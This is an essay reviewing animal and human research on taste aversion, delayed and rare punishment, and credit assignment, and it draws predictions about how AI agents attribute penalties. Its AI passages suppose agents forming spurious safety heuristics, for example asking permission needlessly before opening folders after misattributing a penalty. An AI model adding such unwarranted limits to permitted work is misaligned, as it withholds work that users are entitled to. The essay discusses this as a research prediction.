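| Taste | Shock | Illness | No |
| Taste | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | No (baseline) |

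General wariness can't explain these results, because the four main groups had all had the same experiences of shock and illness.

Another objection was that Garcia and Koelling had presented the cues together. Animals often learn about only the more noticeable of two simultaneous cues, which psychologists call overshadowing. Perhaps rats could blame a noise for illness if there were no taste to blame instead. *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats* (Larsen and Hyde, 1977) tested this with 24 rats over 20 days, making them ill on half the days. For some rats, the water tasted sweet on sick days and salty on safe days, or the reverse, and the spout clicked every day. For the others, the taste never changed and the spout clicked only on sick days.

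The rats quickly learned to avoid the taste that came before illness, even when the illness came 45 minutes after the session. The rats for which only the click predicted illness showed no sign of learning what it meant, even after ten sick days. The taste was the same on safe days and sick days for these rats, so it had not kept them from learning about the click.

Adult rats might have learned from ordinary life that illness tends to follow food. To test this, Domjan and his colleagues used one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear, so the researchers either put saccharin in their mouths or placed the pups on smooth cardboard. Illness put the pups off the taste but not the cardboard, and shock put them off the cardboard but not the taste. A one-day-old rat has had very little chance to learn what causes illness, so the expectation that illness follows food is probably inborn.

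Domjan estimated that fewer than a dozen papers had tested the full combination of cues and outcomes, five of them from his own group, compared with about three thousand on taste aversion. The evidence for selective association is therefore narrow for such a well-known finding, but the later experiments answer the main objections well.

### Illness that comes hours later

In a second surprising result from 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats sweet water to drink and, after various delays, an injection that made them ill. Garcia later wrote that delays of up to 30 minutes made little difference to the strength of the aversion, and American Scientist reports that rats still learned after 75 minutes. By contrast, in Cohen's lever-pressing experiments, a seven-second delay made a shock much less effective.

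Smith and Roll tried longer delays in 1967, using X-rays to make rats ill. Different groups got the X-rays between half an hour and 12 hours after first drinking saccharin (Spector, 2019, *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*). Even the 12-hour group avoided saccharin somewhat, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. With sugar water, the longest delay that produced avoidance was six hours.

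Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, measured the decline more closely. They gave rats saccharin for the first time and injected them with lithium chloride between 1 and 20 hours later. The rats learned an aversion at delays of one to eight hours, but not at 20 hours. Aversions from delays of one to three hours were strong and took seven tests without illness to disappear, while those from delays of four to eight hours had disappeared by the fourth test. With a weaker dose, rats learned the aversion at a delay of four hours but not five.

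The order of taste and illness also mattered. Rats given lithium an hour before the taste learned no aversion to it, so they were not simply linking any taste with any illness that occurred on the same day.

One explanation for learning over long delays is that rats treat only tastes as possible causes of illness. A rat sees, hears and does many things that could have caused a shock in the minute between pressing a lever and getting the shock, but it may taste nothing else in the four hours between drinking and falling ill. The psychologist S. H. Revusky argued that a rat blames the most recent plausible cause, which for illness is the most recent taste. Nearness in time still matters on his account, but a prior expectation determines which events are candidates.

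Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, thought that Revusky was only partly right. If competition were the whole explanation, a rat that tasted nothing else between the taste and the illness should learn the aversion after any delay, but they had found that learning still weakened with longer delays. They suggested that a rat treats a new taste as possibly dangerous and gradually learns that it is safe as hours pass without illness.

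To test this, Kalat and Rozin let some rats drink a new solution twice before a single poisoning, about four hours before and again half an hour before. These rats learned a weaker aversion than rats that drank only half an hour before, and one similar to that of rats that drank only four hours before. The same pattern appeared in all four versions of the experiment, one of which used shorter delays. If blame depended on a fading memory, the second drink should have refreshed the memory, and the aversion should have been at least as strong as after the half-hour drink alone.

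They also showed that rats remember tastes for far longer than a few hours. Rats that had drunk a solution once without harm blamed it less afterward, and this effect was about as strong three weeks later as the next day. One harmless drink worked about as well as three or seven. So a rat that doesn't blame a solution it drank six hours ago has probably not forgotten it. Gallistel instead explains these delays by a comparison of rates.

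Domjan's findings in newborn pups are another problem for Revusky's view. Like adults, the pups associated illness with tastes rather than surfaces, but only if the injection came immediately afterwards. When it came 30 minutes later, they learned nothing. Expecting tastes to cause illness therefore isn't enough to bridge a long delay, and the pups probably also needed a better memory.

### How illness brings back a flavour

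Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how a mouse's brain connects a flavour with an illness half an hour later. Some mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid for the first time, while others had drunk it safely on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after drinking it, the mice got an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

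Both groups had tasted the same drink and suffered the same illness, so a difference between their brains might show where the learning happened. Zimmerman and colleagues stained the brains for a protein that appears in recently active neurons. A network in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, responded more strongly to the new flavour than to the familiar one while the mice drank, while they were ill, and when they tasted the flavour again days later. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala.

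The central amygdala could have linked the flavour to the illness in at least three ways. The neurons that responded to the flavour might have kept firing until the illness began. They might have gone quiet and then become active again when it began. Or the illness might have activated different neurons, which later became part of the memory of the flavour. Zimmerman and colleagues tested these possibilities by implanting fine probes that could record the same neurons from day to day.

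While the mice drank, 34% of the recorded neurons responded to the new flavour and 11% to water. In a separate experiment, 17% responded to a familiar flavour. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking. Zimmerman and colleagues then moved the mice to a different box, so that the first box could not remind them of the flavour, and waited 30 minutes.

Next, Zimmerman and colleagues used pulses of light to switch on neurons in the hindbrain that normally signal illness. This alone can make a mouse avoid a new flavour. The neurons that had responded to the flavour fired again with each burst of stimulation, while neurons that had responded to water changed little. Illness from lithium chloride also reactivated the flavour neurons, but not in mice whose illness-signalling neurons the researchers had destroyed. Those mice also learned less well.

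When the mice tasted the flavour again, the neurons that the illness signal had reactivated most responded to the flavour more strongly than before. In mice that had become used to the flavour without falling ill, the response weakened, and the brain's activity came to resemble its activity when they drank plain water.

The flavour neurons went quiet during the half-hour delay, and the illness signal reactivated them. This counts against the idea that the brain keeps a flavour in mind by continuous firing. Because the flavour and illness signals were then active at the same moment, neurons may still learn from nearness in time even when the events are far apart. But the brain first has to select what to reactivate, and Zimmerman and colleagues describe its preference for recent flavours as one of its "built-in priors".

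An eligibility trace of another kind is still possible, since something must mark the neurons while they are silent. A new flavour raised the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while a familiar flavour hardly affected it. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that PKA has longer-lasting effects that could serve as a chemical trace. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found another candidate, an enzyme called CaMKII, in a part of the rat's cortex that handles taste. When they blocked it 25 minutes after the taste, the rats learned less well from an illness five hours later. Blocking it after four hours made no difference, so the enzyme seems to start a long-lasting memory but not maintain it.

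The mice had only one new flavour to associate with illness, and it is still unknown how the brain would link illness to one of several. Reactivation may also be only part of the process. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, found midbrain neurons that mice need to learn an aversion to fatty food. Switching on these neurons while the mice ate created an aversion without any illness. Switching them on 30 minutes before or after the meal had no effect, so learning through this circuit apparently does require the food and the signal to coincide.

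### Blaming the wrong food

A prior expectation that quickly leads a learner to the right cause can also lead it just as quickly to the wrong one. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein showed this in 1978 with children who were having chemotherapy. Before a treatment that causes nausea, she randomly assigned some to eat an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream called Mapletoff and others to play with a toy (Roitman, 2022, *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*).

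Weeks later, the children who had eaten Mapletoff before the treatment were much less willing to eat it and tended to choose a toy instead. Children who had never tried it ate it happily, as did children who had eaten it before a type of chemotherapy that doesn't upset the stomach. Months after the first serving, Bernstein offered a choice between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The children who had felt sick after Mapletoff ate as much ice cream as the others, but less of it was Mapletoff. They had blamed one harmless flavour after a single coincidence, rather than going off ice cream or eating in general.

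The psychologist Martin Seligman had a similar experience with béarnaise sauce. In Eelen's account, Seligman ate filet mignon with the sauce one evening and was sick that night. The cause turned out to be flu, but he could no longer bear the sauce. Eelen asks why he blamed the sauce and not the steak, the drinks, the restaurant or the other guests, and why the aversion persisted after he learned he had flu.

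Bernstein (1994) writes in *Development of food aversions during illness* that such aversions "seem to defy cognition", because people keep them even when they know that the food did not make them ill. Rats can even acquire an aversion when they are under anaesthetic from before they receive the drug until after it has taken effect, which suggests that the learning needs no conscious reasoning about causes.

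Bernstein also describes a survey of people with food allergies. Those whose allergy made them nauseous came to dislike the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food but still liked it and wished they could eat it. Someone who got hives would probably start eating the food again if they found out it was harmless. Seligman still disliked his sauce after he found out that it was harmless.

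Many people have an aversion of this kind. *Taste Aversions in Man*, a 1974 survey of 696 people by Garb and Stunkard, linked 87% of cases to stomach illness. One bad experience was enough to put someone off a food for years. Bernstein reports that 38% of the people surveyed had had at least one aversion. In two surveys of students, the figures were 57% and 65%. The surveys can't show how many of the foods were wrongly blamed.

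These mistakes can harm people with cancer, who may turn against food they need. Bernstein found that after chemotherapy, patients developed aversions to eggs, cheese and meat more often than to carbohydrates, perhaps because protein foods tend to smell strongly. Aversions can also form when illness comes on gradually. When she gave rats with growing tumours a new diet for ten days, they came to dislike it intensely, and they ate nearly twice as much when she offered them something else. Tumour-bearing rats that stayed on their usual chow did not turn against it. Since a tumour develops over many days, its effects don't follow one meal more closely than another, and the novelty of the diet seems to have decided whether the rats blamed it.

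Novelty can also outweigh recency. Kalat and Rozin cite several experiments in which rats drank both a new and a familiar solution before poisoning and formed a much stronger aversion to the new one, even when they had drunk the familiar one last. Andresen (1989), in *Conditioned food aversions in cancer chemotherapy*, found a similar pattern in 26 adult patients. If patients had eaten a new food before feeling nauseous, they were more likely to turn against that food, however long ago they had eaten it. If all the foods were familiar, they were more likely to turn against the ones they had eaten closest to the nausea.

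Blaming the new food is usually sensible. Someone who has eaten bread a thousand times without harm has good evidence that ΔP for bread is close to zero, but no such evidence about a dish they have just tried. However, no food had made the chemotherapy patients ill, so blaming the new one only determined which harmless food they rejected. Familiarity also does not fully protect a food from blame. Garcia lists experiments in which rats, coyotes, hawks and children developed aversions to foods they already knew.

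### Competition for blame

Because people tend to blame a new food for illness, doctors can use one as a decoy. According to American Scientist, Bernstein and her colleagues found that chemotherapy had less effect on children's normal diet if the children ate something new at the time of treatment. Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, tried this on a larger scale with 209 patients, giving some of them a fruit drink, a piece of halva or an unusual smell before their first treatments. Patients who developed an aversion to the decoy formed 30% fewer aversions to ordinary foods than the other patients, including those given no decoy.

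The comparison is imperfect because patients who form one aversion may differ from those who don't. But we would expect people prone to aversions to have more of them, so the decoy probably helped.

Psychologists explain such effects by competition between cues. Eelen describes one example, called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered. Kamin first taught animals that a light came before a shock. He then presented the light and a tone together before each shock. The animals did not learn to fear the tone, although a shock had followed it every time.

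Rescorla proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. In the formula for eligibility traces, the loss of value depends on the size of the surprise. If the light already predicts the full ten-point penalty, the surprise is zero and the tone gets no blame. If the light and the tone had been equally noticeable and had appeared together from the start, each would have ended up predicting about five points.

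Competition therefore limits false blame, because a learner that can already predict an outcome doesn't start blaming whatever else is present. An inconsistent link between a cue and an outcome can limit it too. Larsen and Hyde's rats that had only the click as a signal drank water with the same new taste every day, and kept drinking it even though they fell ill on half of the days. Larsen and Hyde suggest that this tolerance protects animals from spurious aversions, though it can't help an animal that has had only one bad experience.

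But competition between possible causes can also keep a mistaken belief in place. Someone who already blames milk for their stomach aches may never suspect the medicine they have started taking with it.

Sometimes a plausible cause makes an animal more likely to blame whatever came with it, an effect called potentiation. Garcia describes rats that learned nothing about an almond smell when they smelled it alone and fell ill half an hour later. When the smell came with a strong taste, they learned to avoid the smell even if the illness came two hours later. Hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted odd, they recoiled from the next black mouse on sight but eagerly ate white ones.

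### What the view predicts about AI

A language model already has expectations when it gets its first penalty, because it has learned to predict a vast amount of text in an earlier stage called pretraining. People write many more warnings about deleting files than about writing summaries. The view predicts that a pretrained model will attribute a penalty to whichever action looks most dangerous, regardless of when it occurred in the task.

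On the server this would often lead to the right answer, but the folder the agent deleted looked temporary. Suppose the agent considers such deletions routine and thinks compressing the logs, at step five, is 50 times as likely as any other step to destroy data. By the same calculation as before, compressing the logs gets about 83% of the blame. The agent is as confident as it was when its prior was right, and it will keep deleting folders.

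The view also predicts that a model will tend to blame unfamiliar things. If a job goes wrong after an agent uses a new tool and a command it has run thousands of times, the agent should blame the tool.

Priors should have the most influence when the model can tell what kind of thing went wrong, as Garcia's rats could tell nausea from pain. A complaint about missing invoices suggests a deletion, and a complaint that a stranger has read them suggests a mistake in sharing, but a score of zero suggests neither. The prediction is therefore strongest for agents that read a complaint and write themselves a lesson, and weaker for reinforcement learning from scores alone. If safety training made models refuse because of phrases as innocent as "create a video", that would count against the view.

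Developers could test the view by adapting the 1966 experiment. An agent would do jobs that involved both deleting a file and emailing a customer. Some copies of the agent would then get a complaint about lost data, and others a complaint about leaked information. If priors decide what is blamed, the first complaint should make an agent wary of deleting and the second should make it wary of emailing, even though every copy had done both before the complaint. To rule out general wariness, developers could follow Miller and Domjan and give every copy both complaints, only one of which would be about the job in question.

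Researchers could also penalise an agent for something that looks harmless, such as a date format that corrupts a spreadsheet, and count how many penalties it takes before the agent stops blaming something more alarming.

If the view is right, a model's mistakes about blame will be hard to notice. An agent that wrongly blamed the finance team's folders would start asking permission before it opened them, and most users would think this sensible. They would soon notice a problem if it instead blamed the last thing it did and stopped writing summaries. Someone checking the agent's behaviour would probably share its expectations about what is dangerous, since the agent learned them from human writing. To discover the mistake, they would have to look through earlier jobs and find that the agent had often opened those folders without causing trouble.

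## The view that learners look back from the outcome and compare rates

Gallistel holds that when something good or bad happens, an animal looks back over a record of earlier events and works out whether a suspected cause came closer to the outcome than chance would explain. On this view, the length of a delay matters relative to how often the outcome happens. An hour is long for an outcome that happens every few hours, but short for one that has never happened before.

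In *Time-scale invariant contingency yields one-shot reinforcement learning despite extremely long delays*, Gallistel and Shahan (2024) call this property time-scale invariance. A time-scale invariant learner would need the same number of experiences to learn if every interval in an experiment were ten times as long.

### Informativeness

Gallistel's measure of how much a cue reveals about an outcome is its informativeness, which is the rate of the outcome given the cue divided by the overall rate. For a cue that comes shortly before an outcome, this works out as:

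informativeness = usual interval between outcomes / interval from cue to outcome

*A matter of time* gives the example of lightning, which is more informative about thunder if thunder is rare and follows soon after the flash.

Gallistel explains taste aversions that form over hours by comparing the delay before illness with the usual time between illnesses. Suppose a rat tastes something new and falls ill an hour later. If this is its first illness in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the informativeness of the taste is 2,160. If the rat falls ill every six hours, it is only 6. The rats in the taste-aversion experiments had lived for months without nausea, so a delay of a few hours was relatively short.

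A learner can calculate this ratio after a single outcome. In another of Gallistel's examples, an animal has been in a chamber for six hours when a noise comes on, and a shock follows one second later. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the informativeness of the noise is 21,600. Gallistel puts the odds against a coincidence at about 370 to 1. Those odds are weaker evidence if the animal has many possible cues to consider, because each one is another chance for a coincidence.

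Learners can also make the comparison in reverse, by checking whether the possible cause happened more recently than usual before the outcome. Suppose the rat eats its ordinary chow every eight hours, and that an hour before falling ill it ate both the chow and a food it has tasted only once in 90 days. Dividing the usual interval by the one-hour delay gives a ratio of 8 for the chow and 2,160 for the new food. This could explain why animals and people tend to blame new foods.

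The ratio also rules out possible causes that are always present. In the hundred clean-up jobs, the agent got 0.12 penalties per job overall and 0.40 per job with a deletion, so the informativeness of a deletion is about 3.3. Every job had a summary, so the informativeness of a summary is 0.12/0.12, or 1. Gallistel uses the logarithm of the ratio as the strength of the association, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the summary gets no blame.

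Rescorla found this pattern with real shocks in 1968. He played rats a two-minute tone about every 20 minutes. One group got shocks only during the tone, about one for every four minutes of tone. The other group got shocks at that rate all the time, so both groups got equally many shocks during the tone. The first group, for which the ratio was 10, learned to fear the tone. The second group, for which it was 1, feared the chamber instead.

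### Learning from one late reward

Gallistel and Shahan tried delays far longer than an ordinary eligibility trace could bridge. They first kept rats in a chamber for a long time without food, so that food there would be rare. When a lever appeared, pressing it brought food two minutes later, or 16 minutes later in a second experiment. Presses during the wait did nothing. Each rat had a partner that got food at the same moments, regardless of what the partner did. In most pairs, the rat whose presses produced food pressed more than its partner as soon as the first food had come. The ratios were between 6 and 32.

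Gallistel also cites an experiment by Lett in which rats chose an arm of a T-shaped maze. Lett removed each rat immediately after it chose, returned it to the start of the maze an hour later, and fed it there if it had chosen correctly. The rats still learned which arm to choose.

Learning from one outcome doesn't by itself show that the learner searched its memory. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, people chose a series of actions to reach a goal. After a single success, they repeated the correct action two steps from the goal 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An eligibility trace can explain that result because the action was so close to the reward, but Lett's result is much harder to explain that way.

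Other evidence on time-scale invariance is mixed. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites an experiment by Willett and Rottman in which people learned about causes equally well over short and long periods. But *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* (Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues, 2022) found that mice linked a cue with a reward only when the two occurred within a limited time of each other.

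### Rare outcomes teach more

If the ratio sets the speed of learning, making outcomes rarer should help as much as making them prompter. Gallistel proposes that:

outcomes needed to learn = k / (informativeness − 1)

Here k is roughly the ratio at which one outcome is enough. It varies with the species and the procedure.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested how the rarity of rewards affects learning in thirsty mice. In each trial, a short tone was followed about a second later by a drop of sugar water. The groups differed only in the time between trials. Burke and colleagues counted how many pairings each mouse needed before it began to lick when it heard the tone.

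| Gap between trials | Average pairings needed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

In the first four groups, learning took about an hour and a half in total, however many pairings the mice had. Mice with ten-minute gaps learned as much as those with one-minute gaps from a tenth of the pairings. The pattern did not hold for mice with one-hour gaps, which needed 3.6 pairings rather than the predicted 1.3.

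Control groups ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six pairings a day learned no faster if the pairings were a minute apart, even if they then spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus. Extra tones followed by nothing did not slow learning. Extra drinks of chocolate milk slowed it only a little, so learning speed depended mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

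One finding may contradict Gallistel's theory. When Burke and colleagues gave sugar water after only half of the tones, the mice needed about 45 rewards to learn instead of 94. Halving the rewards halves both their overall rate and their rate after a tone, so the ratio stays the same and the number of rewards needed should too. Gallistel replies that the real signal is the silent gap between the tone and the sugar water, which exists only when sugar water follows. Halving the rewards then lowers the overall rate but not the rate during these gaps, so the ratio rises. This explanation makes the theory consistent with the result, but Gallistel already knew the result when he gave it.

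### Dopamine and the search for causes

Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, conveys the prediction errors that drive temporal-difference learning. A prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose instead that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When such an event happens, the animal searches its memory for what came before. It learns how often the cue precedes the reward, then converts this into how often the reward follows the cue, using Bayes' rule:

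P(reward, given cue) = P(cue, given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The same calculation works for the server. Of the 12 penalties, 8 followed a job with a deletion, and 20 of the 100 jobs included a deletion. The chance of a penalty after a deletion is therefore 8/12 × 12/20, or 0.40, the same as before. The agent has to count deletions and penalties, but it only needs to search its record after each of the 12 penalties.

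Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, and ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In one, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging about 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew stronger in every mouse. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should have weakened slightly as the mice came to expect sugar water there.

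Another test used two cues in a row before the reward. In temporal-difference learning, predictions improve backwards from the reward, so the dopamine response should grow first for the second cue and later for the first, but the two responses grew together.

Jeong and colleagues also taught mice that a tone came before sugar water. When they stopped the sugar water, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still triggered dopamine. The dopamine response faded faster when every tone still led to sugar water but extra drops arrived at random between tones, so that most rewards now came without a tone to signal them.

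Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) give defenders of prediction errors a strong reply in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour meant a 75% chance of water, then gave them extra water at other times, without warning for some mice and after a new odour for others. In both groups, the extra water lowered ΔP for the first odour from 0.75 to 0.25, and the same share of rewards followed that odour. But only the mice that got extra water without warning licked less at the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

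The model from Jeong and colleagues predicted a similar fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none matched the results. A temporal-difference model matched them when it tracked how likely the next trial was to begin soon. This model compares the forecast just after the odour with the forecast just before, which is roughly an estimate of what would have happened without the odour. A learner can therefore be sensitive to contingency without looking back from the outcome.

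*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the looking-back model by suggesting that the mice may have treated the two odours as alike, because both came before the same water. In the group that got a warning, every reward would then still have followed one of these odours. This is plausible, but the model needs the extra assumption to explain the result.

Neither side has settled the argument. Jeong and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, since researchers can choose freely how the model divides up time. The effect of spacing is better established than either theory of dopamine. Burke and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with the standard temporal-difference models they tried. Making the learning rate depend on the time between rewards improved the fit but did not fully correct it.

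### Late shocks reconsidered

Most of this evidence concerns food and drink. Burke and colleagues, however, trained 15 mice with a tone followed by a mild foot shock. Mice whose shocks were about 135 seconds apart learned to freeze at the tone in a third as many pairings as mice whose shocks were 45 seconds apart. This result supports the view for fear, as Rescorla's experiment does, but in both experiments the shock came whatever the animal did, so neither shows that an animal can connect its own act with a shock that comes much later.

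Cohen found that delaying a shock by seven seconds greatly weakened its effect. This seems to contradict the view, but his rats probably pressed the lever often. If a rat presses every three seconds and the shock comes a tenth of a second after a press, the usual gap between presses is 30 times the gap between the shock and the press before it. If the shock comes seven seconds late and the rat has gone on pressing, its most recent press is no closer to the shock than it would be to a moment chosen at random. Lengthening the delay to 28 seconds would then make little further difference, which is what Cohen found.

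Kamin's rats had fewer acts to mistake for the cause of the shock, but the view predicts a delay gradient for them too. If shocks came two minutes apart, the ratio of that interval to the delay would be 12 for a ten-second delay and 3 for a 40-second delay. A better test would lengthen both intervals in proportion, comparing a five-second delay and one shock a minute with a 50-second delay and one shock every ten minutes. If the view is right, both schedules should deter the rats equally after the same number of shocks.

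Liley and colleagues' rats may have accepted more of the late shocks because they discounted them. The view can't explain discounting, because informativeness measures how good the evidence is for a cause, not how much the animal cares about the outcome.

The view predicts the limits of taste aversion surprisingly well. Gallistel's figures imply that k is about 250 in ordinary conditioning with rats and pigeons. For a three-month-old rat's first illness, the ratio is 270 if the taste came eight hours before and 108 if it came 20 hours before. Adaikkan and Rosenblum's rats learned an aversion after eight hours but not after 20. A one-day-old pup has lived for about 24 hours, so a 30-minute delay gives a ratio of at most 48, which could be why Domjan's pups learned nothing at that delay. The match for adult rats is probably partly luck, because a weaker dose shortened the longest workable delay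 to about four hours, and the ratio doesn't depend on how ill the rat feels.

Comparing intervals also can't explain why Garcia and Koelling's sick rats learned to avoid the taste but not the light or the noise, since all three had the same ratio of intervals. A learner that looks back from the outcome still needs some prior expectation about which events to consider.

### What the view predicts about AI

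The view predicts that a rare penalty will teach an AI agent more than a common one. Suppose an agent has done 999 jobs without deleting a folder or getting a penalty. In its next job, it deletes the invoices folder and gets a penalty. The informativeness of the deletion is 1,000. If the agent usually got a penalty in about one job in five, the informativeness would be only 5.

The lesson could still be wrong. If that was also the agent's first job for the finance team, working for the finance team would have an informativeness of 1,000 too. The agent would need a prior, or more jobs, to tell which feature predicts the penalty. A single rare penalty could produce a spurious safety heuristic as easily as a sound rule, because the penalty's rarity makes every unusual feature of the job look more informative.

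If the result with chocolate milk carries over, rarity should count separately for each kind of penalty. An agent that often gets complaints about formatting should still learn a lot from its first complaint about lost data. But rare penalties may produce weaker avoidance in the end. Burke and colleagues' mice needed fewer rewards to learn when sugar water followed only half of the tones, though they ended up licking less than half as much at the tone.

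The view also predicts that an agent that can search its own record will cope with long delays. If the finance team complained three weeks later, the agent could look for the last time it touched the invoices, however many jobs it had done since.

Gallistel would not expect this from ordinary training. He writes that many trials in quick succession produce fast learning in large language models but not in brains. Standard training methods change the weights a little at a time and have no rule that gives a penalty more influence because it is rare. The prediction is therefore strongest for agents that keep a log and can read it.

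Developers could test this by giving two groups of agents the same number of jobs. The first group would make a mistake and be penalized in one job out of ten, and the second in one out of a hundred. If the agents learn like Burke and colleagues' mice, the second group should learn about ten times as much from each penalty, and both groups should end up equally cautious. Developers could then repeat the test with the penalties three weeks late, and erase the logs of half the agents before the penalties arrive. The agents without logs should learn much less than the others.

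## The view that rare punishment usually fails to teach

The views described so far disagree about what a learner blames for a punishment, but they all assume that it blames something. A more pessimistic view is that rare punishment usually leaves a learner's behavior unchanged. The learner notices and dislikes the bad outcome but never works out which of its acts caused it.

The pessimistic view is about acts that usually go unpunished. Burke and colleagues' finding that rarer rewards taught mice more seems to contradict it, but in their main experiment the rewards were rare only because a long time passed between trials. If one reckless deletion in fifty draws a penalty and nothing else does, ΔP for reckless deletion is only 0.02, however long the agent waits between jobs.

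### Punishing only some acts

Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), in *Fixed-Ratio Punishment*, rewarded animals with food from time to time and also punished every nth response. The animals reduced their responding more slowly and less completely than when every response brought punishment. At first they responded slowly just after a punishment, even though the next one was furthest away, and sped up as it approached. Later they settled into a steady but reduced rate.

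Kaufman (1966), in *Intermittent punishment of responding maintained by variable ratio reinforcement*, found a starker difference in five students responding for rewards. In three of them, shocks after every response stopped all responding, but the same shocks had no effect when they came intermittently, even at average intervals as short as 0.8 seconds.

Kaufman explains the students' behavior by how the shocks were scheduled, without assuming any failure to learn. The occasional shocks depended mainly on how much time had passed, so a student who responded half as often would have got nearly as many shocks for about half the reward. It made sense either to stop altogether or to continue at full speed, and all but one of the students did one or the other.

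Most comparisons of rare and frequent punishment have a similar problem. A rat shocked for one press in ten gets far fewer shocks than a rat shocked for every press, so it may keep pressing simply because the food is worth the shocks. To show that rarity makes it harder to learn what causes the punishment, researchers have to find out what the learner knows or keep the total amount of punishment the same.

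Occasional punishment can also work well. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, rats that got a shock for every tenth press of one lever pressed it much less than a safe lever. Frequent punishment can fail, as in *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration*, where some rats kept pressing for heroin even though every press brought a mild shock.

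### Fearing the shock and blaming the lever

A rat might keep pressing a lever that leads to shocks because it hardly minds the shock, because it badly wants the food, or because it doesn't know that pressing causes the shock. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They trained 48 rats to press two levers for food, then made one lever also produce a signal followed by a shock. This let them measure how often each rat pressed before the shocks began, how much it reduced its pressing during the signal, and how much it avoided the lever that caused the shocks.

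Fifteen rats learned to avoid that lever and kept pressing the other. The remaining 33 pressed both levers only a little less than before. Yet the two groups had pressed equally often before the shocks, and the signal reduced their pressing to a similar extent. The 33 rats therefore seemed to want the food and fear the shock as much as the others. Across all 48 rats, those that feared the signal more were no better at avoiding the punished lever.

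Stronger shocks didn't help either. The researchers had raised the shock more for the rats that kept pressing, but these rats still didn't single out the lever that caused it. Pain sensitivity doesn't seem to explain why some rats resist punishment, since no difference in it was found between resistant and sensitive rats by Solinas and colleagues or in the heroin study.

When Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues sorted the rats into three groups rather than two, the smallest group was four rats that were too cautious at first and avoided both levers, but later learned which one to avoid. The largest group, of 27 rats, never learned to treat the two levers differently.

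If fear doesn't make a rat avoid a particular lever, the rat presumably avoids it because it knows what the lever does. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* (Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight mice, which alternated between two levers every five minutes. Both levers produced food, but every eighth press of the first lever also produced a shock. During the five minutes with the second lever, each mouse received shocks at the same times as in the previous five minutes, whatever it did.

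The mice pressed the first lever less within a day, and the difference grew over three days. They did not press the second lever any less. This experiment included the matched shocks that Church found missing from earlier comparisons. Estes found instead that rats pressed less even when the shocks never followed a press, but his shocks were severe and these were mild. A stronger shock might have made the mice wary of both levers.

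The mice are also a counterexample to the view that rare punishment usually fails to teach, since they learned quickly even though seven in eight presses went unpunished. However, they had only one lever at a time, which may have made the cause of the punishment easier to identify.

### Planets and pirates

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, turned the rat experiment into a computer game. The 135 players saw two planets and could click on either to trade with it. Each trade had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes the game changed:

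- Each click on one planet had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship. Six seconds after the ship appeared, it attacked and took 20% of the player's points.
- Each click on the other planet had a 20% chance of attracting a different ship, which did no harm.

Players knew that pirates might steal from them, but not what attracted the ships. The best strategy was to trade only with the safe planet. After nine minutes, 43 people strongly preferred it, while the other 92 clicked on both planets about equally and made no overall gain.

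The 92 had put in as much effort and disliked the attacks just as much. They had also learned the Pavlovian association between the pirate ship and the attack, but not that their own clicks attracted the ship.

If the problem is missing knowledge, supplying it should help. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this in three experiments with 404 students. After nine minutes of play with the pirates, players were told which planet was attracting the pirates and had to pass a quiz on this before a final three-minute round.

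The researchers had excluded nearly half of the 775 people who took part, mostly students working for course credit, because they failed checks on whether they were paying attention. One might wonder how hard the rest were trying. But Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, repeated the experiment with 267 people from 24 countries, who were paid and could win a cash bonus, and the results were almost identical:

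| Group | Avoided the pirates' planet before being told? | And afterwards? | Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Yes | Yes | 104 (26%) | 70 (26%) |
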